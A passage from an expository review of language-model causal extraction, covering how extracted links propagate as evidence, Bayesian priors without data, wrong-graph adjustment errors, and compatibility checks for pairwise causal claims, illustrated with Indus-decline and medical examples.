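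Sng and colleagues acknowledge that the debate may not have made the answers more accurate, and another of their experiments shows that answers can be consistent without being accurate. They gave the models a made-up list of links and presented it as a description of the true graph. Inconsistency fell from 50 to 13.9 per cent, almost the same improvement as debate produced, because the models followed the list.

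Longer debates have the same weakness. Sng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Du and colleagues in which models converged on one answer after several rounds, and accuracy rose with more rounds and more models. Debate can work when one model can derive an answer and another can verify it, as in arithmetic. But when the dispute is about a cause in the distant past, each model can draw only on the accounts in its training data, and the other models were probably trained on the same accounts.

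## What goes wrong when extracted links are used as evidence

Every link in a graph looks the same, whether it came from a careful reading, a model's memory or a vote among five models. People may then treat any link as evidence about the world. A historian might cite "river drought → abandoned cities" to explain the Indus decline, and a relief agency might send its pumps wherever a graph links blocked drains to flooding.

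### From one link to a conclusion

The chance that an extracted link is true depends on whether the source asserts it and on how often such sources are right. Either the source asserts the link or it doesn't, so the two cases add up:

P(true) = P(true if the source asserts it) × P(source asserts it) + P(true if it does not) × P(source does not)

Suppose the source asserts 85 per cent of the links that a program attributes to it, roughly what the better models achieved on ReCITE. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the asserted links are true, and that 30 per cent of the links the model added by itself happen to be true. The last two numbers are invented, and in archaeology nobody knows the real ones. Then

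P(true) = 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.51 + 0.045 = 0.555

Better extraction can't help much here. A program that never misread anything would raise the result only to 0.6, but sources that were right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 0.725 with the same program.

The figure of 0.3 may be too low for familiar subjects. When Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 irrelevant posts about Hurricane Irma, every link it returned matched the expert graph. A link that the model wrongly attributes to a text can therefore be more likely to be true than one it extracts correctly.

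Most explanations need several links. One account of the Indus decline might run from weak rains to a low river, then to less trade, lost income and finally departure. If each of the four links has a probability of 0.555 and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.555⁴ ≈ 0.09

Each step is more likely than not, but the probability that the whole story is true is less than 0.1. The link between rain and river flow is in fact close to certain, but accounting for that raises the probability only to about 0.17.

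Links from the same source are rarely independent. Suppose all four links in a chain come from one book. The book is equally likely to be by a careful author, whose links are true 80 per cent of the time, or a careless one, whose links are true 31 per cent of the time. Each link then has a 0.555 probability of being true, and the whole chain has a probability of (0.8⁴ + 0.31⁴) / 2, or about 0.21, compared with about 0.09 if the links were independent. If the links were either all true or all false, the chain's probability would be 0.555, the highest possible value. Dependence can also lower the probability. If a program joins links from rival accounts, evidence for one may count against another, and the probability that all of them are true can fall to zero.

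Even four true links don't guarantee the conclusion. The drought may have reduced a few merchants' income, but not by enough to empty a city. The conclusion could also be true for a different reason, for instance if the drought ruined the harvest.

### A prior with no data to correct it

In Bayesian terms, 0.555 is a prior, a probability assigned before looking at data. Data change it through the rule

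odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data if the link is real) / P(data if it is not)

Suppose one analyst gives an extracted link a probability of 0.555 and another, who trusts the model more, gives it 0.9. If a dataset is 20 times more likely without the link than with it, their probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.31. A second, independent dataset of the same strength lowers them to 0.003 and 0.02, so both analysts now think the link is very unlikely despite their different starting points. Without data, the likelihood ratio is 1, and they stay at 0.555 and 0.9. The second analyst may build a detailed history on the link and find that everything fits, but this is not evidence for the link, because the history was built by assuming it.

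*CausalGuard* (2026), a method for estimating the effects of treatments when the causal graph is uncertain, shows the same thing in a working system. A language model proposes links, and the method weights each candidate graph by

log weight = fit to the data + log of the probability the language model gives the graph

The first term can grow with the number of observations while the second stays the same size, so the model's output affects the ranking of the graphs less as observations are added. If there are no observations, only the second term is left, and the model's output alone determines the ranking.

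Even with data, a correlation alone can't show which of two variables is the cause, as *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* points out. The likelihood ratio between the two directions is then 1, even with a million observations, so the data don't change whatever the model guessed about the direction.

### Three wrong graphs

A reversed link can lead people to treat a symptom. Suppose the true graph is infection → fever and a program extracts fever → infection. Let 20 per cent of patients have the infection, and let fever occur in 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of the others. Among patients without fever, only 2.7 per cent are infected. Someone who believes the reversed arrow will expect a drug that suppresses fever to cut infections from 20 per cent to 2.7. In fact,

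P(infection | do(no fever)) = P(infection) = 0.20

The drug cools the patients and cures nobody.

A second mistake is to adjust for a step through which the cause works. Suppose an agency digs wells in villages chosen by lottery, and the true graph is wells → harvest → families staying. Harvests are good in 80 per cent of the villages with wells and 40 per cent of those without. Ten per cent of families leave after a good harvest, and 50 per cent leave after a bad one.

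| | Villages with wells | Villages without wells |
|---|---|---|
| Families leaving, all villages | 18% | 34% |
| Families leaving after a good harvest | 10% | 10% |
| Families leaving after a bad harvest | 50% | 50% |

The wells reduce departures by 16 percentage points. But if a program has reversed the first link to harvest → wells, the harvest appears to cause both the wells and families' decisions to stay. An analyst who follows that graph will compare only villages with equal harvests, find no difference in departures, and conclude that the wells were useless. The data in this example are perfect, so the error comes entirely from the graph.

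Missing a shared cause can make a useless action look effective. In the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, a large American drug trial that began in 1965, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among patients who took their pills faithfully than among those who didn't. The placebo can't have caused that gap. The patients' health and habits probably affected both their pill-taking and their survival. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, recount that adjusting for the covariates available in 1980 reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later analyses with better-chosen variables and better statistical methods reduced it to 2.5.

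In that case, we can tell which adjustment was better because the true answer is close to zero, but usually we can't. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, note that two researchers with the same data but different graphs may disagree even about the direction of an effect, and that only an experiment in the same population could show whose estimate was less biased.

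### Measured damage

Huntington-Klein and Murray used the Coronary Drug Project to test whether models choose the right variables to adjust for. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 172 variables that experts had accepted or rejected over four decades. In one of the better set-ups, Claude flagged 80 to 86 per cent of the variables that experts had chosen, but also 65 to 74 per cent of those they had rejected. A flag therefore raises the odds that experts would choose the variable by a factor of at most 1.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent.

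Some of the false alarms come from the scoring. In that set-up, Huntington-Klein and Murray counted a variable as a confounder even if the model answered that it was only statistically related to pill-taking and to death. Asking the model directly flagged fewer variables, but the answers were unstable. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options altered the result for 37 per cent of variables with Claude and 66 per cent with GPT-4o. The study used 2024 models and didn't estimate the gap in death rates with the variables the models chose.

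Aziz and Brookhart had GPT-4o and o1 draw 15 graphs for a hypothetical study of whether statins prevent heart disease. They checked the graphs against seven factors in a standard risk score. Race was missing from all 15, and cholesterol from six. Using a risk score for this check is debatable, because a factor that predicts heart disease is a confounder only if it also affects who gets statins. Cholesterol clearly does, since doctors prescribe statins to lower it.

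Cholesterol is also an intermediate step, because statins work partly by lowering it. A study should therefore adjust for cholesterol measured before treatment but not after. One of the graphs had a two-way arrow between statins and cholesterol, which Aziz and Brookhart suggest may reflect this change in cholesterol's role over time. They would have used a separate variable for cholesterol at each date. If an extracted claim omits the date, an analyst can't tell from it which measurement to adjust for.

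Not every wrong link does this kind of damage. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) proved that the right causal order of the variables is enough to choose a correct adjustment if no shared cause is missing from the graph, because an analyst can adjust for everything that comes before the cause. If the order puts an effect before its cause, the adjustment is wrong for at least one pair of variables.

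In the earlier rainfall example, the extra link rainfall → trade is harmless because it leaves the order intact. The false link discharge → harvest is also harmless if someone has data, because adjusting for rainfall will show that discharge has no effect on the harvest. Without data, nobody can adjust for rainfall, so the false link stays.

The right causal order can be hard to get from a model. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about pairs of variables in a 20-variable medical network, the answers formed more than 3,000 loops, so no order could fit them all. Asking about three variables at a time, and using GPT-4 to break ties, removed the loops and left one true link pointing against the order. However, their proof assumes that no shared cause is missing, and a historian can almost never be sure of that.

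One wrong answer can also corrupt neighbouring links. Suppose an algorithm has learned from data that rainfall, river discharge and trade form a chain, but can't tell which way the arrows point, so it queries a model about discharge and trade. If the model's answer is trade → discharge, the algorithm must also draw discharge → rainfall, which is wrong too, because two arrows meeting at discharge would contradict the data. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, criticise an earlier method for this kind of cascade.

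*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential* tested a hybrid of a language model and PC, an algorithm that infers causal links from data. PC normally removes a link if the data show that two variables are independent once others are held fixed, but the hybrid had to keep every link the model proposed. This improved results overall. On a graph of bus delays in Sweden, F1 was 0.57 for PC, 0.31 for the model and 0.67 for the hybrid, though some false links survived because the algorithm couldn't delete them.

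Assuming that a link doesn't exist because the model didn't propose it made results worse. When the researchers forbade half of the links that the model hadn't proposed for an Alzheimer's graph, the hybrid's F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.55. By contrast, forbidding links that experts had ruled out on the bus graph raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.70. It is therefore risky to read a missing arrow in an extracted graph as a sign that there is no effect.

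The researchers also tried to prune the hybrid's links with statistical tests, and F1 fell. As *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* describes the procedure, it removed the links with the smallest p-values first, which are the ones with the strongest evidence of dependence. The drop in F1 therefore doesn't show that data can't be used to remove a model's mistakes.

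These studies assessed graphs and choices of variables. None of them tracked what happened when someone based an actual policy or treatment on a wrong link, so the harm from a bad decision is still shown only through worked examples like the wells.

### Whether a model's links should count at all

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, a 2025 position paper by Xingyu Wu and colleagues, argues that language models should not decide, even indirectly, whether a causal link exists or which way it points. Under this rule, a discovery algorithm could not use a model's links as fixed constraints or even as soft priors that shift its scores. A model could still help with the search, for example by suggesting which graph to try next, as long as a score based on data determines which graph is chosen.

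Part of the case is theoretical. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable only from its direct causes:

language model: P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

causal model: P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × P(X₂ | causes of X₂) × …

The first formula holds for any text, including a textbook that describes every causal link correctly, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn to report. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes therefore doesn't follow. The formula does mean that nothing in the training objective guarantees a correct report.

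Their experiments on text used six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5. The models did better with explicit causal words such as "because" than with phrases such as "pave the way for", and some did worse when the text stated the effect before the cause. Precision and recall fell steadily as filler between cause and effect increased to 150 words, while filler before or after the pair mattered less. These findings are useful for judging how accurately older models read a source, but they don't help judge whether the source is right.

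Giving the models numerical data didn't help much either. With 100 observations of three variables, they got worse at identifying dependence as the numbers gained digits, until they were close to guessing. Adding data raised GPT-4o's F1 on five of 14 standard networks and lowered it on the other nine.

Soft priors are questionable mainly because the language model's probabilities may not reflect how likely its claims are to be true. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, stated confidence tracked accuracy poorly. A weaker objection is that soft priors add quantities on different scales. A common data score, BIC, grows with the number of observations, while the model's contribution doesn't, so one can outweigh the other. This is a fair criticism of a badly scaled prior, but Bayes' rule also adds the log of a prior to the log of the data's probability, which BIC approximates, and a prior is supposed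 to matter less as data accumulate.

In the most practical experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether data would correct GPT-4's mistakes when its links were used as soft priors. They gave GPT-4 either carefully edited background text or ordinary web text about the 14 networks, then fed its links into a scoring method. The method rejected few of the wrong links in either case. The edited text led to fewer mistakes, but only because it often stated the correct links outright, and they suspect that similar prompts explain many published successes. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its synthetic tests. A language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph, and the paper warns against treating them as realistic.

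Wu and colleagues don't fully follow their own rule. In their recommended method, a model removes unlikely pairs before the search starts. Unless a later step restores a removed pair, the model's output rules out a link between its two members.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) restates the strict view with an exception. An AI agent may explain methods and retrieve background knowledge, but it may supply links, directions or priors only if a user or expert explicitly adopts them as assumptions. The main reason is that once a model's suggestions enter a graph, nobody can tell whether an arrow reflects the data, a common belief or the wording of a prompt. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) also keeps models out of the decision, and argues that the usual ways of training them can't overcome the problem.

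Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan made the best-known case for using models' judgments in a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024. Vashishtha and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's knowledge, even if imperfect, can help decide which of two variables is the cause. Sharma also co-wrote two papers that narrow the claim. *Causal Order* proposes taking only the order of the variables from a model, because asking about two variables at a time can't separate direct from indirect causes. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential* found that models did much worse on newer graphs than on the popular ones they had memorised. It still argues for combining models with data, since even memorised links can save a scientist time on the familiar part of a problem.

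Several methods from 2026 respond to the strict view by using data to determine how far to trust the model. *PRCD-MAP* (Shan and Zhou, 2026) learns a separate level of trust for each link, which falls to almost zero if the prior is uninformative. Using a model's links raised AUROC by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. Shan and Zhou report that rigid constraints, by contrast, do well when the prior is nearly perfect but much worse when part of it is wrong.

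Peng and colleagues run three data-driven algorithms and accept the answers that all three agree on. They test the language model on 30 of the variable pairs with agreed answers to estimate its reliability, then give it a weighted vote on the pairs where the algorithms disagree. On a network of 76 variables, their graph needed 28 corrections, compared with 69 for the next-best method that used a language model.

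*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scores each disputed link on two statistical measures and on the language model's judgment, which gets less weight if the model's repeated answers differ. The method keeps a link if its total score is positive and the link creates no loop.

### The same dispute without data

All of these methods depend on data, which archaeologists and historians often lack. The table shows what would be left of each.

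| Proposal | What the model may do | What checks it | What is left without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Guide the search | A score based on data | A search with no way to pick a winner |
| Zheng and colleagues | Suggest assumptions | Algorithms and expert approval | Whatever the expert approves |
| Shan and Zhou | Supply a prior | Trust learned from data | A prior with no measure of trust |
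| Peng and colleagues | Vote on disputed links | Agreement among algorithms | An untested vote |
| Batool and colleagues | Contribute to a score | Two statistical measures | The model's judgment alone |

The strongest reply to the strict view therefore fails in these fields. Shan and Zhou bound the expected harm from a bad prior, but the bound is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of observations, so it offers no protection as T approaches zero. They also warn that their method needs a minimum amount of data before its trust levels are reliable.

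The strict view that only data may decide also loses much of its force when there are no data. A prior can't undermine an algorithm's guarantees or outweigh a data score if neither exists, and the model has no table of numbers to misread. Taken literally, the strict view would also prevent historians from accepting any causal link, including those they have argued over for a century.

The argument about mixed origins is stronger when there are no data, because an analyst can't delete a suspect link and rerun the algorithm to see whether it returns. Unless someone records where each link came from, nobody can later tell a link from the model's memory from one in a field report. The exception for expert approval also becomes the main way links enter the graph, and that approval is only as good as the expert's own reasons. If a historian approves a link because it sounds right, the approval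 adds very little to the model's guess.

Using links as a list of hypotheses survives almost untouched, because a false entry costs only the time it takes to investigate it. A weighted prior is harder to defend, since the weight has to come from somewhere. It can still be reasonable when someone has to act. If clearing a drain would prevent flood damage should the link be real, it's worth doing when

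0.555 × damage prevented > cost of clearing the drain

If an extracted link has a probability of 0.555, a relief agency can act on it by clearing a drain, because that is inexpensive, and would do so even if the true probability were much lower. It shouldn't evacuate a hospital because of the same link without first sending someone to check. A historian is deciding what to report as true, not which action to take, and one who states every link with that probability as fact will be wrong nearly half the time.

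## Checking a set of claims for contradictions

Without data, a historian can still compare claims with each other. Suppose a model extracts the claims that the falling river ruined trade, that the loss of trade emptied the cities, and that the falling river played no part in emptying the cities. At least one of these claims is probably wrong.

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test for algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. They run the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and look for conflicts between the graphs. In their opening example, an algorithm infers that X affects Y when it analyses them with one third variable, but that changing X does nothing to Y when it analyses them with a different one. The two conclusions can't both be right, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't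 expose the conflict.

Graphs are compatible if a single larger graph could produce all of them when some of its variables are left out. In the earlier example, rainfall feeds both the river and the fields, and the river carries trade. Leaving out the river's discharge turns rainfall → discharge → trade into rainfall → trade, while leaving out rainfall leaves discharge and the harvest confounded. This check uses only the graphs, so it also works for claims from a language model.

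The test can reveal errors but can't show that a graph is correct. Faller and colleagues ran one algorithm on 100 simulated datasets that met all its assumptions, and it still often contradicted itself. After adjusting for how densely linked the true graph was, its incompatibility score had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in its graph, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in errors. This version of the score also used the data. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for a good enough score. They also describe an algorithm that never contradicts itself even though its graphs are worthless. It sorts the variables by an arbitrary rule, draws an arrow from each one to all the later ones, and marks every pair as confounded.

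### Three rules for a list of pairwise claims

In *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, Jahn and Janzing (2026) adapt the idea to claims made by people or language models. They start with two claims about every pair of variables, one on whether either causes the other (and which way) and one on whether the two are confounded. Four variables make 6 pairs, and 20 make 190. "Causes" here includes indirect effects, because a claim about two variables doesn't specify any variables between them.

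According to Jahn and Janzing, one causal graph can account for the whole list if and only if the list follows three rules:

- Loop rule: following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.
- Chain rule: if a chain of arrows leads from A to B, the list also includes A → B.
- Confounding rule: if a confounding path joins A and B, the list marks A and B as confounded.

A confounding path has an arrowhead pointing at each of its two ends and no variable along the way where two arrowheads meet. The simplest is discharge ← rainfall → harvest. Another is discharge ↔ harvest → famine, where ↔ stands for a claim of confounding. Whatever affects both discharge and the harvest also affects famine through the harvest, so it confounds discharge and famine.

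These rules are weak for small lists and strict for large ones. With three variables, 19 of the 27 possible sets of answers about cause and direction satisfy both the loop rule and the chain rule, so a model that answered at random would pass 70 per cent of the time. With four variables, 219 of 729 sets pass, or 30 per cent. With seven, only about one in 1,700 does. Passing is more impressive on a long list, but language models don't answer at random and may have learned claims that are consistent but false.

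### Counting the edits

Few lists follow every rule, so Jahn and Janzing measure how far a list is from doing so:

incompatibility score = the fewest edits that make the list follow all three rules

An edit adds or removes one arrow or one claim of confounding, so reversing an arrow takes two. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. A computer can quickly check whether a few edits would be enough, however, and if they wouldn't, the exact number hardly matters. Jahn and Janzing therefore use an approximation with three steps:

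1. Put the variables in an order that most of the arrows follow, and delete the arrows that point backwards. The program builds this order by placing variables with no incoming arrows at the front and those with no outgoing arrows at the back. If there are neither, it takes the variable whose outgoing arrows most outnumber its incoming ones.
2. Find the arrow whose deletion most reduces the number of missing end-to-end arrows, and delete it. Repeat until no deletion helps, then add the end-to-end arrows that are still missing.
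3. Keep the arrows fixed and treat the claims of confounding in the same way, deleting those that cause the most violations and then adding the ones that are still missing.

The total is never below the exact score, and it is zero only when the exact score is zero.

### A worked example

Take drought (D), river discharge (R), crop failure (C) and the abandonment of the cities (S). A model answers the questions about all six pairs:

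| Pair | Causal claim | Confounded? |
|---|---|---|
| D and R | D → R | No |
| D and C | D → C | No |
| D and S | Neither causes the other | No |
| R and C | R → C | Yes |
| R and S | Neither causes the other | No |
| C and S | C → S | No |

The arrows form no loop, so step 1 changes nothing. But D → C → S and R → C → S are chains, and the model's answers rule out both D → S and R → S. In step 2, the program compares possible deletions and removes C → S, because then no chain reaches S and no end-to-end arrow is missing. Removing R → C would still leave D → S missing, and removing D → R or D → C would leave both D → S and R → S missing. The remaining confounding path, R ← D → C, joins a pair already marked as confounded in the model's answers, so step 3 changes nothing. The claims are consistent after one edit, and the score is 1.

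The deleted link may be true. If crop failure did empty the cities, the model's claims that drought and the falling river did not contribute are wrong. Correcting the list would then take at least three edits: adding D → S, adding R → S, and marking R and S as confounded because drought affects both. The single deletion scores better because the score depends on the number of edits, not on what happened historically. Counting edits also makes the last link in an explanation especially vulnerable to deletion, since every earlier cause reaches the outcome through it.

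A historian shouldn't simply accept the program's repair, but can use it to narrow down which claims to reread, namely the link from crop failure to abandonment and the denials that conflict with it. If the model took the link from an excavation report and guessed the denials, the link probably deserves more trust than the denials.

#### A fault in the confounding rule

The confounding rule also rejects some correct lists. Suppose drought (D) harms crops (C) only by lowering the river (R), and there are no hidden causes. The correct list is then D → R, R → C and D → C, with no confounding. But R ← D → C looks like a confounding path, so the rule requires a claim that R and C are confounded. They aren't, because drought affects crops only through the river, but the list doesn't record how drought affects crops.

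Jahn and Janzing's proof does not cover this case. It joins the underlying causal routes to make a confounding path between R and C, but here the joined route passes through R twice, so it is not a valid path.

The fault doesn't change the score of 1 in the worked example, but it increases the number of edits needed to keep C → S from three to four, because the rule also requires a claim that C and S are confounded. The effect is much larger in longer chains. For seven variables in a simple chain with no confounding, the three-step program would give a correct list a score of 15, because it would add a claim of confounding for every pair that excludes the first variable.

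### Results on invented graphs and language models

To test the score, Jahn and Janzing generated random causal graphs, worked out the correct list of pairwise claims for each, and added a known number of errors to each list. The average score rose with the number of errors, and hidden variables made little difference. For small or sparsely linked graphs, the score was close to the actual number of errors.

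For larger and denser graphs, the score was too high. Jahn and Janzing attribute this to the approximation. They argue that undoing the errors would always make the list consistent again, so the exact score can't exceed the number of errors. That argument fails if the correct list already breaks the confounding rule, which it often will in a dense graph, so the rule probably explains part of the excess.

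They then questioned language models from six developers about seven facts that vary between countries: population density, literacy, income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. Each model answered questions about all 21 pairs in ten separate runs. Only one of the resulting graphs scored zero, and it was complete, meaning that it claimed a causal effect and confounding for every pair. A complete graph has no missing claims for the chain and confounding rules to detect, so it only has to avoid loops to score zero.

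Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave complete or nearly complete graphs in every run and was the only model that never broke the confounding rule. Such graphs are uninformative because they rule out almost nothing. A list that denies every effect and all confounding would also score zero. Jahn and Janzing warn against judging claims by compatibility alone. They note that a specific claim, such as a causal link with no confounding, is easier to refute and so worth more if it survives.

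They also compared only the graphs with at most two-thirds of the possible claims, to reduce the advantage of vague answers. Among these, models that are stronger overall tended to have lower scores. The lowest score was 4, for a Claude Opus 4.6 graph with 11 arrows and 14 claims of confounding. Even this graph needed several changes, though some may reflect the fault in the confounding rule.

The wording of the questions may also have created contradictions. The prompt's instructions were to claim an effect only if changing the cause would "significantly" change the outcome, and to claim confounding only if it explained most of the correlation. Suppose literacy raises income by 0.4 on a standardised scale, income raises happiness by 0.4, and literacy affects happiness only through income, so its effect on happiness is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A model that ignores effects below 0.3 would correctly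 accept the first two effects and reject the effect of literacy on happiness, but its answers would be scored as a contradiction.

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models struggle to combine effects. It used a math word problem to test whether the effects that models gave for parts of a causal path matched those for the whole. Errors increased with the complexity of the path for every model except OpenAI's o1.

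### Why the numerical score needs data

Jahn and Janzing's second score is for claims that give the size of each effect. It requires a correlation matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of variables varies together across many cases.

Suppose three variables, X, Y and Z, all have correlations of 0.5 with each other. A model claims that X raises Y by 0.5, X raises Z by 0.5 and Y raises Z by 0.5. Each claim by itself fully explains one correlation, but together they explain too much:

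effect of X on Z that runs through Y = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

remaining direct effect of X on Z = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

correlation of Y and Z caused by X = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

total explained correlation of Y and Z = 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625

The measured correlation is only 0.5, so the claims can all be true only if some hidden cause cancels exactly 0.125. Jahn and Janzing consider such cancellations implausible. They assume that a model with all the variables should need less hidden confounding than separate models of each pair, because it can explain some correlations by shared causes that the pairs leave out. Their compatibility score is

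squared correlation left unexplained by the separate pairs − squared correlation left unexplained by the full model

added up over all pairs. Here it is 0 − 0.125², or about −0.016. A negative score counts against the claims, while a positive one is inconclusive.

On the seven country variables, many language models scored below zero, although randomly chosen effects had a positive average score. Stronger models tended to do better, but the pattern may depend on the choice of variables. In a January 2026 preprint, Jahn and Janzing used a different set of five variables, including fertility and child mortality, and a small Gemma model had the best score.

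In simulations, fewer than 100 observations were usually enough to tell whether the score was positive or negative. But the Indus decline provides only one observation, with no measured values for most of the variables, so the score can't be calculated. The rules for arrows and confounding don't require measurements, although the prompt in the country experiment included the correlations, which may have helped the models answer.

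### Consistent mistakes and harmless contradictions

A false set of claims can pass every check. Swapping the words "drought" and "abandonment" throughout a consistent list leaves it consistent, because the rules depend only on the pattern of arrows, but the new list might include the claim that the abandonment of the cities caused the drought. A popular but mistaken history is even harder to catch. Writers have usually removed its internal contradictions, so a model that learned it will reproduce a coherent set of claims.

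The opposite mistake is to reject a list that has no real contradiction. Many causal diagrams show only direct links, which needn't follow the chain rule. For example, a chain might run from weak rains to a low river, less trade, lost income and departure. Its four arrows are consistent, but the list gets a score of 2 because it lacks the six indirect arrows that the chain rule requires. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a model lost marks if it reported an indirect effect as a link. Anyone calculating a score first needs to know whether the model was asked for direct links only or for indirect ones too.

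If we convert direct links into a list of total effects by adding every missing end-to-end arrow, the list automatically follows the chain rule, so checking it is pointless. Missing arrows are a particular problem for claims extracted from documents, because an archaeologist who never discusses whether drought reduced trade hasn't denied it. The chain rule can therefore expose a contradiction only if the text contains an explicit counterclaim, such as "drought played no part in the abandonment". Jahn and Janzing leave incomplete lists to future work.

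Even an explicit counterclaim may be compatible with a chain of causal claims. A mild drought may lower the river slightly, and a very low river may stop the boats, but it doesn't follow that a mild drought stops the boats. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) warns that joining causal pairs from different contexts can create false chains of this kind, especially if event descriptions omit details. Many extraction systems drop the conditions on a claim, so they can create contradictions that aren't in the sources.

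Effects can also cancel out. If drought drove farmers into a city and an equal number of traders out of it, the city's population wouldn't change, although drought affected both groups. Jahn and Janzing's rules rely on faithfulness, which excludes exact cancellations. This assumption is reasonable for most systems, but a historian who writes that drought had no overall effect on a city's size may mean that its effects cancelled out.

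When authors disagree, a claim graph should keep both sides, so it makes more sense to check each author's claims for contradictions separately. A contradiction within one book may come from a misreading or from the author's own inconsistency.

#### Feedback and loops

A loop often occurs because the model got the direction of cause and effect wrong, as with the thousands of loops that Vashishtha and colleagues got from GPT-3.5. Asking about one pair at a time makes loops likely because nothing forces the answers to be consistent with each other. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) uses the share of graphs that contain a loop as one measure of quality. It doesn't report this share for a method that avoids loops by design, because it would always be zero. A loop-free graph from such a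 method is therefore not evidence that the model's answers were consistent.

But real systems can have feedback. Fewer people may mean that nobody repairs the canals, which ruins harvests and drives more people away. Saklad and colleagues report that 90.4 per cent of the graphs in ReCITE, the collection of diagrams from published papers, contain at least one loop. On average, 63.6 per cent of the variables in a graph belong to a loop, and half the graphs contain eight or more loops. These figures overstate how common loops are in research generally, because Saklad and colleagues searched for papers with causal loop diagrams, which researchers choose to show feedback. Still, a program that automatically deleted loops would damage most of these experts' diagrams.

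Dating the variables solves the problem in principle. Instead of a single variable for population, the graph can have one for each period:

population in period 1 → canal repairs in period 2 → harvest in period 3 → population in period 4

When each variable has a date, causal arrows must run forwards in time, so any loop that remains is an error. Dates also rule out reversed links, since a harvest in period 3 can't affect the population in period 1. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* uses this kind of reasoning in its prompt, which asks a model to list the causal directions that must exist and those that time or logic forbids. The prompt covers all the variables in one question so that the model can consider them together.

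Assigning the variables to periods makes the list of pairs much longer. Four variables over three periods become 12, and the number of pairs rises from 6 to 66, although time order settles the direction of causation for most of them. Archaeological dates may also be too imprecise to put events in order. If the evidence places both the canals' decline and the people's departure within the same century, it may not show which began first, and any order a model gives would then be a guess.

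### Finding an order in inconsistent answers

When answers conflict, it may still be possible to recover the order in which causes precede effects. Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2026) do this without data in *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*. For every pair of variables, A and B, they repeatedly ask a model, in different wordings, whether A causes B and whether B causes A. Each direction's score is its share of "yes" answers, and the arrow is drawn in the direction with the higher score. If the scores are equal, the direction is left undecided.

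Suppose a model gives these answers about drought (D), trade (T) and abandonment (S):

| Pair | Share of "yes" answers, first direction | Share of "yes" answers, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| D and T | D → T: 0.9 | T → D: 0.1 |
| T and S | T → S: 0.8 | S → T: 0.4 |
| S and D | S → D: 0.3 | D → S: 0.2 |

Taking the higher score in each row gives the loop D → T → S → D. The method offers two ways to deal with it. The cautious option leaves the direction of every arrow in the loop open, then restores any direction that is necessary to avoid a new loop. Here it leaves all three directions open. The other option searches for the complete order with the highest total score:

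D, T, S: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.9

S, D, T: 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.6

T, S, D: 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2

The other three possible orders score 1.5 or less, so the method puts drought first, then trade, then abandonment. It reverses S → D because the model's confidence was lowest for that pair. If several orders tie for the highest total, the method returns all of them.

Baldo and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 12 graphs, including nine from papers on epidemiology and public health. They counted how many causes the method placed after their effects. On four graphs, every order it returned was correct. They also compared the method with an earlier language-model method and with algorithms that each had 1,000 simulated observations. Baldo and colleagues' method had the lowest error on seven graphs when the simulated relationships were linear, and on eight when they weren't.

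The comparison is slightly unfair to the algorithms. Many of them leave some directions open, and Baldo and colleagues averaged the errors over every order that remained possible. The model may also have learned about some of the published graphs in training. The cautious option was less useful on most graphs because it left too many directions open to estimate the effects from data.

The method guarantees a correct order only if, for every true cause and effect, the model answers "yes" more often for the right direction than for the wrong one. If the two can tie, the method guarantees only that the true order is among those it returns. This condition is demanding, and nobody can check it without data or reliable records. A model that repeats the same mistake in every wording will produce a high score for the wrong direction. The method also produces an order from any set of answers, including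 random ones, so getting an order is no evidence that the answers were accurate.

An order also does not establish that any cause had an effect. Placing drought before abandonment rules out the claim that abandonment caused the drought, but the two may be unrelated. Known dates can improve the order, because a user can give the direction that fits the dates a score of 1 and exclude the reverse. If sediments show that the drought began centuries before people left, the user does not need the model to judge which came first, and needs its guesses only for pairs that nobody has been able to date.

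## Tracing each link to its source and the evidence behind it

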